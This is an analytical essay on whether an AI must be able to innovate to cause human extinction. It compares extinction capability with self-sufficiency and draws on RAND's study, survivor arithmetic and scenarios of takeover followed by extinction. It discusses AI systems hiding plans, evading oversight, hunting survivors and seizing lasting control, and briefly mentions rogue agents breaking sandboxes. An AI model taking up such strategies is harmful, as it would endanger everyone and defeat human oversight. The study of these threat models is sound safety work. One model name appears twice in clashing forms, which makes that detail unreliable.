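# Must an AI be able to innovate to destroy humanity? Killing everyone compared with running a civilisation without people

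## The claim, and the four abilities it separates

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the dispute over this risk is about how capable a system would have to be to pose it. Some people hold that an AI that cannot discover anything new cannot threaten humanity's existence. This view is appealing because running an industrial civilisation takes a steady supply of new solutions, and a machine that can only apply what people have already worked out seems poorly suited to replace them.

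The opposing argument is that killing people and replacing them are different tasks, and that killing them may require much less ability. A system that could never design a chip factory might still kill everyone. It might stop running soon afterwards because nobody would be left to repair the power lines, but that would be too late to save anyone.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* defends a related view, that algorithms trained to imitate people present no extinction risk, while granting that other kinds of AI might. It distinguishes systems by how they were trained, whereas the dispute about innovation is about what a system can do, however it gained the ability.

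### Four abilities in one data centre

Suppose an AI system runs in a single data centre next to a solar farm. Technicians drive in every morning, and a few robots do some of the work inside. The example is simplified, but it is enough to show the differences between four abilities that are easily confused.

*Extinction capability* is the ability to bring about the death of every human being, whatever happens to the system afterwards. The system in the data centre has it if some course of action open to it would end with everyone dead, including the technicians. Even if the cooling pumps then failed and the chips stopped working within a month, the system would still have had extinction capability. A system that could kill most of humanity but could not reach scattered survivors would not have it.

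*Self-maintenance* is the ability of AI systems to keep their existing hardware powered and repaired for a stated time without human labour. For example, a system has five years of self-maintenance if, after the technicians stop coming, its robots can clean the solar panels, replace failed parts from a storeroom and keep the pumps going for five years. The definition includes a stated time because almost any data centre with a backup generator could run for an hour without human labour.

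AI systems would be *self-sufficient* if they and their infrastructure could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if all humans died. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed this as a milestone for forecasters in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). For the data centre, it would mean making new chips, panels and robots from raw materials to refill the storeroom when it ran out, and then building a second data centre, and a third.

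*Open-ended innovation* means continuing to produce new knowledge and technology beyond what the system was given, including for problems nobody foresaw. For example, the mine supplying quartz to the chip plant might give out, or the panels might corrode in a way that no manual describes. A system with this ability would work out something new, while one without it would be stuck when known techniques failed, even if it could apply all of them faster and more accurately than any engineer.

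A system can have some of these abilities and lack others. The software in the data centre might be able to design new materials but not maintain itself, because it depends entirely on the technicians to keep it switched on. A well-stocked site with good robots might maintain itself for five years but be unable to hurt anyone. The disputed combination is self-sufficiency without the ability to innovate.

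Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs, which can happen without anyone dying. In the example, the technicians still drive to work every morning, but they take their orders from the system. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology for Understanding AI, described such an arrangement in a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* In his scenario, an AI model makes all the high-level decisions, and people wear cameras and receive exact instructions through earpieces. Lee thought this could in theory happen a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hoped nobody would put up with it.

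Control of that kind could also come first and extinction much later. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to a 2025 study by the American research institute RAND, argues that a system which had gained lasting control could bring about extinction at any later date, with old technology if need be. So a system that lacked extinction capability might acquire it through a takeover.

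### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the case against treating innovation as the test of danger fits into four lines:

1. Extinction capability comes at a lower level of ability than self-sufficiency.
2. Self-sufficiency needs open-ended innovation.
3. Extinction capability does not need open-ended innovation.
4. So inability to innovate does not make a system safe.

The conclusion needs only the third line. If a system could kill everyone without being able to invent anything, then proving that a system cannot invent anything does not prove it harmless. The claims about self-sufficiency explain why the opposite view is tempting. Someone who hears "an AI that ends humanity" may picture a machine civilisation spreading over the empty Earth, which would have to be self-sufficient. If self-sufficiency requires open-ended innovation, that person is right to think that a system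 incapable of such innovation could never create that civilisation. On this argument, though, they are wrong to assume that an AI must be able to sustain a civilisation before it can kill everyone.

Abilities cannot all be ranked on a single scale, which makes the phrase "lower level of ability" unclear. Suppose that killing everyone took exceptional skill at persuading people and hiding a plan from them, while running mines and chip plants took only ordinary amounts of both. Even if running the mines required invention and killing everyone did not, a system could become able to run the mines first. The ordering in the first premise, that some system will be able to kill everyone before any system can live on without people, is therefore a forecast about how AI will develop. It does not follow from the two premises about innovation, so it needs its own evidence.

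The conclusion is also modest, because something that "does not make a system safe" need not make it dangerous. A chess program, for example, cannot innovate outside chess or maintain a power grid, and it cannot kill anyone either. The four lines also contain nothing about whether a system that could end humanity would ever try.

### The reply from dependence

The main counter-argument concerns that gap. AI Impacts (2023), in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, considered what would happen if a "transformative" AI, one powerful enough to remake society, killed everyone while it still ran on today's kind of infrastructure. People maintain the data centres, run the power stations, and make the spare parts and chips. A system that killed them would destroy what keeps it running, so the killing would amount to murder-suicide.

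A system with long-term goals, meaning goals that depend on the state of the world years ahead, would therefore have strong reason to leave people alive until it could manage without them. The threshold that matters for such a system is self-sufficiency. It would not kill everyone as soon as it could, because doing so before then would defeat its goals.

If self-sufficiency needs open-ended innovation, this point reverses the original argument's conclusion. A system that cannot innovate can never become self-sufficient, so if it has long-term goals, it loses by killing the people it depends on. Its inability to innovate would then protect people. Both sides can use the same premise about self-sufficiency, but they disagree about whether a system's dependence on people would determine what it did.

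The reply applies only to AI systems that have long-term goals and recognise their dependence on people. AI Impacts concedes that a transformative AI might not have long-term goals, but adds that there would then be less reason to expect it to seek control over as many resources as possible, which is the usual explanation of why it would kill people. The reply also gives a system a reason to keep people working, but the system could still rule them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

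### From "the same second" to self-sufficiency

The AI Impacts post was a response to one sentence in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to be lethal. In that sentence, he wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful system looks at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

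The list item that contains this sentence begins with another claim that matters as much here. Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently powerful system would have little trouble working its way up to "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". By the time it strikes, the system he has in mind can already do without people, or soon could. AI Impacts asked what would happen to an AI if everyone in something like present-day society dropped dead. To that extent, the two were describing different situations. Yudkowsky's doesn't illustrate the idea that killing everyone takes less ability than surviving without them, because the system he imagines could do both.

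RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined only whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. That ability is very nearly extinction capability as defined above. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

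They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, but not impossible. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need, including the ability to keep operating without human support, because it would have to take further action after society began to collapse in order to kill everyone.

In the AI Impacts reply, a system that depends on people has a motive to hold back, whereas Vermeer's account implies that it would break down before finishing the job, whatever its motives. If he is right, causing extinction requires some ability to self-maintain. The system would need to maintain itself for as long as the follow-up took, which could be far shorter than the indefinite future that self-sufficiency covers.

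Cotra published her essay on 5 January 2026, during an argument over whether AGI had already arrived. One commentator had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, basically qualified. Cotra disagreed, but she thought the term was too vague to be worth arguing about much, and she proposed a milestone that people could picture, "a completely self-sufficient AI population". She defines it as "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure" such that, if all humans died at once, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and the robots that can build and maintain that industry.

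In two footnotes, Cotra specifies that "indefinitely" means until the AIs approach hard physical limits, and that the AIs need only keep copying and running themselves. They need not train more capable successors, although she expects that they would. Invention is not part of her definition. She argues separately that long-run growth would require new science, so a reader could accept her definition but reject the premise that self-sufficiency needs open-ended innovation.

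To meet the definition, the AIs must be deployed as well as capable. The system in the data centre might be fully able to run a power station through robots. But if those robots do not exist, and people still build and repair power stations by hand, the system may be unable to get the robots built after everyone dies and before the electricity fails. Cotra gives much the same example, and allows that the AIs might find a creative way out, in which case they would be using invention to make up for missing equipment.

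She counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage. Once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, she expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who finds that implausible disagrees with her about how the future will go, and she wanted a milestone that would bring such disagreements into the open.

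Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar test as a definition of AGI in a post on X. Coinlive and ChainCatcher report that he would apply the term to an AI powerful enough to continue civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had a robot body. Buterin admitted that this would be very difficult to measure, but thought it captured what many people mean by the difference between the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly needs human input, and a self-sufficient form of life.

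Both tests consider what happens after humanity suddenly disappears, but Buterin supplies the robot body, while Cotra counts only the robots, mines and factories that exist on that day. The data centre's system could therefore pass his test for years while failing hers only because nobody had built the machines. Buterin's test also requires the system to continue a civilisation, which might only mean keeping it steady, whereas Cotra's requires a population that keeps growing.

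Even with the sharper definition, the boundary will be hard to recognise when we are near it. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are everywhere, people still do odd tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. In her debate with Lee, she suggested tracking weaker milestones, such as how many people a given population of AIs still needs and whether those people must be specialists or could just follow the AI's directions. She said that whether the number is a million or a thousand matters a lot for judging the threat. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of people, coerced or willing, could be enough to keep the machines running.

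## What it takes to kill everyone

The first premise, that causing extinction takes less ability than self-sufficiency, depends partly on how hard it would be to kill everyone. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025) attempts to work that out.

### RAND's three cases

The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a conclusive extinction threat from AI, so one sound scenario would have refuted them. They asked how an AI might exploit three dangers commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society would not have counted.

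The RAND team found the nuclear case the least threatening. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer thinks some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, because there are too many people spread too widely. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

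In its report, the team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer goes further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He says the key limitation is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw a species-ending pandemic coming, and an AI would somehow have to reach them.

The third case was geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate. Vermeer does not think that an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, since people would move to wherever they could still live, even the poles. But the team judged that somebody who set out to overheat the planet could in principle make all of it uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", then adds that it is unclear how AI might be instrumental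 in it. Because the hypothesis was about AI, this result only partly refutes it, showing that people could conceivably be driven to extinction but not that an AI would make the difference.

RAND concluded that extinction was implausible in all three cases unless someone was deliberately seeking it, and that even then the constraints would be severe. Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need:

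- an objective to cause extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

He says that an attempt would fail if it lacked any one of the four, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

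The objective on this list is a motive, so an AI could be capable of causing extinction without it. The other three items are abilities, and none of them is the ability to invent. However, an AI that controlled physical systems still could not kill everyone unless a means of doing so already existed or someone devised one.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should confine itself to three fields, and that the team was trying to predict the choices of something vastly smarter than themselves. The objection rightly limits RAND's negative findings, because a fourth means might work where the nuclear one failed. However, the Observatory's post does not name a fourth means, and one reader commented that a counterexample would have been the natural first step. RAND's four requirements would also mostly still apply, since an AI using some unforeseen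 means would have to act on the physical world and deal with any survivors.

### The last survivors

The United Nations and other bodies put the world's population at about 8.2 billion in the mid-2020s. At that size, even a 99% death rate would leave about 82 million people alive.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82,000,000 |
| 99.9% | 8,200,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
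| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Vermeer uses the example in the third row, a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people, which would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 1,000, a cause would have to kill about 99.99999%. Going from 820,000 survivors to 820 adds less than 0.01% of humanity to the death toll, but the cause could miss only one person in ten million, rather than one in ten thousand.

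Even this understates the difficulty, because a percentage makes survival look like luck, when it also depends on whether the cause reaches people. Suppose a cause reaches a fraction *e* of humanity and kills a fraction *f* of the people it reaches. The number of survivors is then 8.2 billion × (1 − *ef*). If *f* is 1, the survivors are the 8.2 billion × (1 − *e*) people the cause never reached, and making it deadlier would not reduce their number.

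The million survivors would be people on remote islands, in bunkers, or in communities that closed themselves off in time, rather than a random sample of the population. RAND points out that an actor could combine several methods, so that each would need to kill fewer people on its own. If two methods each killed 99.9% of people, and surviving one did not affect the chance of surviving the other, about 8,200 people would be left. But remoteness protects against many dangers, so people who survived one method would be more likely than average to survive the other, and the true number could be far higher.

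Most of the difficulty of killing everyone lies in killing the last survivors. A single event that spreads by itself might cause the first 99% of deaths, but the rest would have to come from finding individual people who are hard to locate and are trying to stay alive.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about arguments for extinction in general. They treat global disruption, the collapse of civilisation and extinction as separate outcomes, none of which automatically implies the next. They write that an AI-driven process that devastated the world's institutions would need "an additional mechanism to eliminate all surviving humans". Evidence that AI could wreck an economy or a power grid does not show that such a mechanism exists.

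### Could a few thousand people recover?

The system might not have to kill everyone itself if a small enough group of survivors would die out anyway. Vermeer says that "a few thousand people" could eventually revive the species. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used a similar number, counting any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. This was a rule for scoring forecasts rather than a biological finding, but it means the tournament's forecasts concern an outcome slightly easier to bring about than the death of every human being.

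Reducing the population from 8.2 billion to 5,000 would mean killing about 99.99994% of people. Killing 99.99% would leave about 820,000 alive, more than 160 times the 5,000 threshold.

The number of survivors is only a rough guide, though. Five thousand people in one valley could marry, trade and share out skilled work, but they would be much worse off in a hundred groups of fifty that didn't know where the others were. Survivors of a pandemic might also carry the disease, and survivors of extreme warming would have to live in whatever climate remained.

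Whether survivors could rebuild industry is a separate question from whether they would die out. People lived without industry for nearly all of human history, so a remnant that never built another power station could still last for a very long time. Survivors would also have advantages their ancestors lacked, including tools, books, improved crops and the knowledge that things like vaccines and engines are possible. But industrial society has already used up much of the fuel and ore that was easiest to reach, which could slow or prevent a second industrial revolution without killing anyone.

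*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, which gives a rough idea of how dangerous such a long recovery would be. If natural hazards had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about *e*<sup>−30</sup>, or one in ten trillion. At 1 in 100,000 a year, it would have been about 5%. The annual risk was therefore probably below 1 in 100,000, and even at that rate a thousand-year recovery would carry only about a 1% chance of natural extinction.

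That calculation is too optimistic for two reasons. Only a species that had survived could do the calculation, so its record was bound to look favourable. More importantly, the record describes a species spread over large areas, not a few thousand people in a damaged world. RAND's team raised this second problem in a passage that The Sociable quotes, warning that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived, because that population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

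So a system that killed 99.99% of humanity and then broke down might cause extinction if the survivors died out through bad luck, but it would not have had extinction capability.

### What forecasters made of the difficulty

The 2022 tournament brought together experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the Institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill a large share of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

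Dividing the second number by the first shows roughly how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 30% for the experts and about 11% for the superforecasters. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any individual forecaster's view, but both groups evidently expected most catastrophes to leave survivors.

The forecasts for engineered pandemics show a much bigger drop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's results to estimate annual risks for a future period in which such pandemics had become possible. The superforecasters' numbers gave a 0.08% annual chance of a genetically engineered pandemic and a 0.00016% annual chance of extinction from one. Dividing the second by the first gives a 0.2% chance that such a pandemic would cause extinction. The experts' numbers were 0.58% and 0.02286%,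 which gives 3.9%. These results depend on the paper's assumed start date for the dangerous period and its assumption of constant risk within it.

An AI might look for the people it has missed, which a pandemic cannot do. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that participants gave AI the highest risk of extinction and suggests that this may be because an AI "can deliberately hunt down survivors". That explanation is the blogger's guess, but it is consistent with the gap between 0.2% for pandemics and 11% for catastrophes of all kinds.

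A forecaster might give a low number because killing everyone is hard, because nobody is likely to build an AI that would try, or because people would probably stop it, so these figures don't measure difficulty alone. Vermeer doubted that such forecasts, which he says often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100 for AI, are of much use to policymakers. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so its participants judged AI without the evidence that has appeared since. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of the literature, describes the subject as deeply uncertain and says only that human extinction may seem unlikely but "cannot be ruled out".

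### Outlasting the collapse

An AI that has to find survivors one community at a time must keep running while it searches. RAND's team concluded that, in the pathogen case, once enough people had died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down".

To see how long the system might have to maintain itself while it kills the survivors, suppose that 820,000 people survive the first catastrophe and that the system kills nine in ten of those left each year. After two years 8,200 people remain, which is enough to revive the species by Vermeer's figure. After three years there are 820, and the expected number falls below one only after six years. The rate is invented and probably too high, because the people still alive in the fifth year would be the hardest to find. Births would also add to their number.

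On these numbers, to kill everyone an AI would have to keep its computers running for about six years, along with the robots or other equipment it used to reach survivors. It would have to do this without human mechanics. A data centre with only a large battery would fall far short of that.

Self-sufficiency still requires more than killing everyone does, because a large enough store of spare parts might last six years but not indefinitely. How long real machines can run unattended is an engineering question, but as long as killing the survivors takes years rather than generations, a system could do it without being able to make a single new chip.

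The gap between being able to kill everyone and being self-sufficient is narrower than the original argument suggests. That argument was about a system that could kill everyone while relying on people for its upkeep until the end. If follow-up is necessary, such a system would fail before it finished. To keep going, it would need equipment such as general-purpose robots and automated power supplies, which is much of what self-sufficiency requires. Investment in robots would therefore bring both capabilities closer, and the ability to cause extinction might arrive only shortly before self-sufficiency.

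RAND's pathogen scenario assumed that generally capable robots would have to be common, but the Observatory doubts that the attack itself would need them, because an AI could hire people or otherwise convince them to do the work. That seems right before a catastrophe, when an AI with money could find people to work for it without their knowing what they were part of. It is much less convincing for the follow-up, when the AI would have to kill the survivors. Money would be worthless by then, and the only people left to recruit would be those same survivors.

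A system would also need a motive to kill everyone. Killing the last few thousand people would take more effort per person than killing the rest, and people hiding in remote places without industry could do little to obstruct the system's later plans. A system that wanted resources or safety might therefore stop well short of extinction. Only a system that aimed to kill everyone, or that regarded any survivor as a threat, would have reason to continue until nobody was left. This supports RAND's inclusion of an objective to cause extinction among its conditions.

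A system might kill the last people unintentionally if it kept expanding its mines, factories and power stations until people had nowhere left to live. But a system that could do that would already be self-sufficient before people died out, which is the reverse of the order in the first premise.

### Causes that need no operator

The comparison changes if the cause of death keeps working without the AI. The system does not have to maintain itself after the collapse if everything needed to kill the last survivor has happened before its machines fail.

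RAND's geoengineering case comes closest to this. Vermeer describes changes to the atmosphere that would last for hundreds or thousands of years, far longer than any machine would have to run to cause them. The Sociable lists the minimum requirements for this scenario as organising industry on a large scale, hiding both the intention and the effects, and having extinction as the objective. The list doesn't include the ability to operate without human maintainers, which is one of RAND's four conditions for AI extinction threats in general. Vermeer included that condition because follow-up would be necessary once society started to collapse, but little would be needed if the whole planet had become uninhabitable.

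If a cause of extinction already affects everyone, nobody has to find the last survivors. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) projects what would happen if all births had stopped in 2024. It doesn't propose a way this could happen, and AI plays no part in the calculation. With people dying at the usual rates for their ages, about 480 million would still be alive in 2104, and the last would die roughly 30 years later, 109 years after births ended. People on remote islands would die out too, because they would grow old with no children to replace them.

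The paper makes a similar projection in which fertility declines rather than stops, and adds that real death rates would probably be higher because too few people of working age would be available to support the old. In either case, nothing would have to keep the process running for it to finish.

A cause that needs less follow-up may take longer to work. A pandemic that killed within weeks would give people little chance to respond, but some would survive. A process that took decades might reach everyone, but billions of people would have those decades to notice, investigate and reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the loss of humanity's ability to reproduce from extinction because getting from one to the other depends on assumptions about biology, the technology people still have and how they might intervene. RAND's requirement that an AI conceal its actions matters most for a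 slow process, since the system would have people to maintain it throughout the preparation, but those people would also be watching it.

Killing people differs most from replacing them when the cause of death sustains itself and nobody can reverse it, because the AI that started it could stop working long before the last person died. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that AI might conceivably lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. RAND's results make that easier to imagine for a cause of this kind than for one that needs years of pursuit, although organising heavy industry in secret would not be simple.

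So the first premise is strongest for irreversible causes, but there is little evidence that an AI could start one. RAND was willing to call only one such threat real, and could not say what an AI would add to it.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory's main reply to RAND is that an AI could avoid the problem of survivors by taking control first and causing extinction later. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered. Those deaths were about 0.01% of the population, whereas 99.99999% of people would have to die to leave fewer than 1,000 alive worldwide. The Observatory argues that conquerors seldom kill all their new subjects because they only need to show enough strength and break enough of the resistance. It also expects persuasion to help, since an AI might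 manipulate people's beliefs until many of them did not resist at all.

Rotterdam is a suggestive comparison but a poor measure of how much force control requires. The bombing came after several days of invasion by a large army, which then occupied the country. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The occupation also ended after five years, while the Observatory's argument depends on control that lasts. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that to establish what they call permanent disempowerment, one must show that people have lost influence over their future and also explain why they could never get it back.

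If control lasted, it would remove most of the difficulties described above. People would keep repairing the system's hardware, so it would not have to act within the few days or years before that hardware failed. It could wait for better robots or have people build them. A commenter defending the argument beneath the post says that an AI in this position would have billions of years to do whatever it wanted. There might also be no hidden survivors to find, because people would not have had a catastrophe to hide from.

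Another commenter objected that this "moves the goalpost". The commenter wrote that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that might cause extinction, and that losing control of AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity. The weapons themselves would not change, but an AI in control could make people easier to kill with them. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons depends on people being numerous and dispersed, and a government that wanted to change either condition might eventually do so.

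The first part of the objection is stronger, because in the Observatory's answer takeover comes first. The level of ability that matters most is then the level a system needs to gain and keep control. That level could be well below self-sufficiency if, as Cotra thinks, AI systems could hold power while people still did essential physical work. It could also be below the level needed to kill everyone directly, which is what the Observatory means by calling the bar for loss of control "a lot lower".

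Killing everyone would still require a highly capable AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and says they resemble the rogue agents some people fear.

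RAND's list also includes several of these abilities. An AI needs deception and access to physical systems whether it attacks at once or takes control and waits. The exception is the ability to carry on without people, which an AI in control could put off acquiring for as long as it kept some of them alive and working.

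## Whether the means of killing must be newly invented

Vermeer's four conditions for an AI to cause extinction do not include inventing anything, but they assume that some means of killing everyone is available. If none exists yet, someone has to invent one. The third premise of the original argument, that being able to cause extinction does not require open-ended innovation, then depends on how much invention that would take and whether the AI would have to do it.

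### Three things called innovation

The word "innovation" covers at least three activities, and a system could be good at one and hopeless at another.

*Applying known methods* means using a technique that somebody has already worked out, as the system in the data centre does when it follows a manual to replace a failed pump. Applying a known method can still produce new knowledge. For example, a 2003 calculation about how black holes form in very small model universes proved too laborious to finish. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Fable 5.2 has now completed it, largely on its own.

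*Searching a defined space* means looking for an option that succeeds when someone else has set both the options and the test of success. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, found winning moves that professionals would rarely have played, but people had supplied the board, the rules and the definition of winning.

In *open-ended innovation*, nobody has set the options or the test for judging them. When the quartz mine runs out, the system has to decide for itself what would count as a solution and then deal with any new problems the solution causes.

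Search can be hard to distinguish from open-ended innovation, as it would be if the search covered every possible computer program. But a system that fails when the quartz runs out may still be excellent at searching, which could be enough to make it dangerous.

### A formal definition

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a series of "artifacts", which might be designs, theorems or strategies for a game. The observer studies the first *t* of them and then tries to predict artifact number *T*. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

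- **Novelty.** For every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T′* > *T* with *L*(*t*, *T′*) > *L*(*t*, *T*). However much the observer has studied, something harder to predict is always coming.
- **Learnability.** Whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, *L*(*t′*, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*). Studying more of the series always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

For example, suppose a workshop releases a series of aircraft designs, each building on the one before, and an engineer who has studied the first *t* designs predicts design *T* with an error of *T* − *t*. After studying three designs, the engineer's error is 2 for the fifth design, 7 for the tenth, and larger for later ones, so the series is novel. After studying eight, the engineer's error for the tenth falls to 2, so the series is also learnable.

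A television showing random static fails the first condition because, once a viewer has learned what static looks like, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the viewer may keep being surprised, but the second condition fails because studying the old channels does not help to predict the next one.

The result depends on who is watching and for how long. Hughes and colleagues point out that a mouse could not learn anything from a series of aircraft designs, and that an alien who knew far more about aerospace than we do might find nothing new in them. As an example of the effect of time, they cite AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world, which stopped surprising people after about a month of training.

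The definition does not require a system to be useful or broadly capable. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had learned from its earlier ones, but they note that this kind of play cannot by itself discover new science. If a machine civilisation needed open-ended innovation, that innovation would have to cover mining, robot repair and everything else that could go wrong.

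The time limit matters more for the argument about extinction. A system might need to invent only one new weapon, whereas a self-sufficient population might need to keep inventing forever. So the third premise could be true even if every existing means of killing were inadequate, but the conclusion would have to be narrower. A system that could not invent anything might then be safe, but one that could search well for a few months might not be, even if it could not innovate indefinitely.

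Hughes and colleagues also argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended, since it could do a wide range of things better than any human, and people make discoveries. If that is right, a superintelligence that cannot invent is impossible, and the dispute is about less capable systems. They judged that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended because they had learned from fixed datasets, but they allowed that retraining a model or giving it new material to work with weakens this argument.

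### Means that exist, means nobody has built, and means nobody has thought of

How much invention a killer needs depends on the state of the means.

| State of the means | What remains to be done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Gain control of it and use it | The world's nuclear weapons |
| People know the principle but have not built it | Build it on the necessary scale before anyone intervenes | Deliberately overheating the planet |
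| Nobody has thought of it | Discover that it is possible, then design and build it | None can be given |

Only the last row requires a discovery. The middle row may require a lot of engineering, and engineering on a new scale usually creates problems that no manual covers. But many of those problems have a clear test of success, so a system good at searching might solve them.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. A country would build it, bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set the device off. Kahn called this the Doomsday Machine. He used it to test ideas about deterrence and rejected it, partly because nobody could control it well enough.

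The computer in Kahn's example only has to count explosions. It cannot invent, plan or persuade anyone, and it could not run a power station, but it would have extinction capability. If the device did everything at once, the computer would not have to outlast the people it killed. Extinction capability therefore does not *logically* require any inventiveness in the system that has it, because people could have done all the inventing beforehand.

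Kahn's example shows that the inventor and the killer can be different, but it leaves open whether an uninventive AI could kill everyone, because Kahn assumed that the device existed, and the device is the difficult part. An uninventive system can use whatever people and other AI systems have invented, and that stock grows over time. A model stored today and left unchanged for thirty years could become more dangerous because there would be more dangerous things for it to use. An inability to innovate therefore cannot make a system permanently safe.

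### The case that invention is needed

RAND's three cases support the objection that no existing means would clearly kill everyone. A system with only today's means might kill an enormous number of people and still be unable to reach the last few thousand. It might have to invent something to kill them.

People would also adapt. They would isolate themselves, develop treatments, cut off power to data centres and change whatever had made the first attack possible. A system that could only apply known methods could not produce new attacks in response to these defences. Under the formal definition, its behaviour would stop being novel to anyone who studied it long enough.

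Suppose a system knows twenty ways of reaching isolated communities and survivors learn to defeat four of them each year. After five years it would have none left. In the earlier example, where the system killed nine in ten of the remaining survivors each year, about eight people would still be alive at that point. Both rates are invented, but they show that when follow-up takes years, a fixed set of methods might run out shortly before the last survivors are killed.

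This argument is strongest against a slow, visible attack, and much weaker if the damage is irreversible by the time anyone notices. Adaptation would also become harder as a catastrophe went on. Eight billion people might easily defeat four methods a year, but eight thousand might find it impossible, because survivors in scattered groups would have few laboratories and little way of sharing what they had learned.

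A creative defender does not always beat an uncreative attacker. Go professionals are creative, and AlphaGo beat them by searching. Its advantage depended on the rules of Go, which limit what an opponent can do. In a real conflict, people could try to shut the system down or do other things it had not anticipated, so its success would depend on whether it had prepared for enough of their possible responses before it began.

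### Deutsch on creativity

The physicist David Deutsch gives a deeper reason to think that invention matters. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and later essays, he argues that people differ from other things because they can create new explanations. He calls them universal explainers, meaning that they could in principle come to understand anything that can be explained. In his view, speed and memory don't give a program this ability, however well it performs the tasks people set it.

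Deutsch holds that the laws of physics allow a computer to do whatever a brain does, so some program could be creative, and that program would be a person. But he thinks nobody yet understands creativity well enough to write such a program. On this view, the important difference is between minds and the ordinary programs people have written so far, and making those programs better at set tasks will not turn them into minds.

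Even if Deutsch is right that people can in principle solve any problem, they might not solve it in time to survive an attack by an uncreative AI. Smallpox has no creativity, yet it killed people for thousands of years before anyone invented a vaccine. Humanity survived long enough to invent one because smallpox left most people alive, whereas an attack that killed everyone would leave nobody to find a solution.

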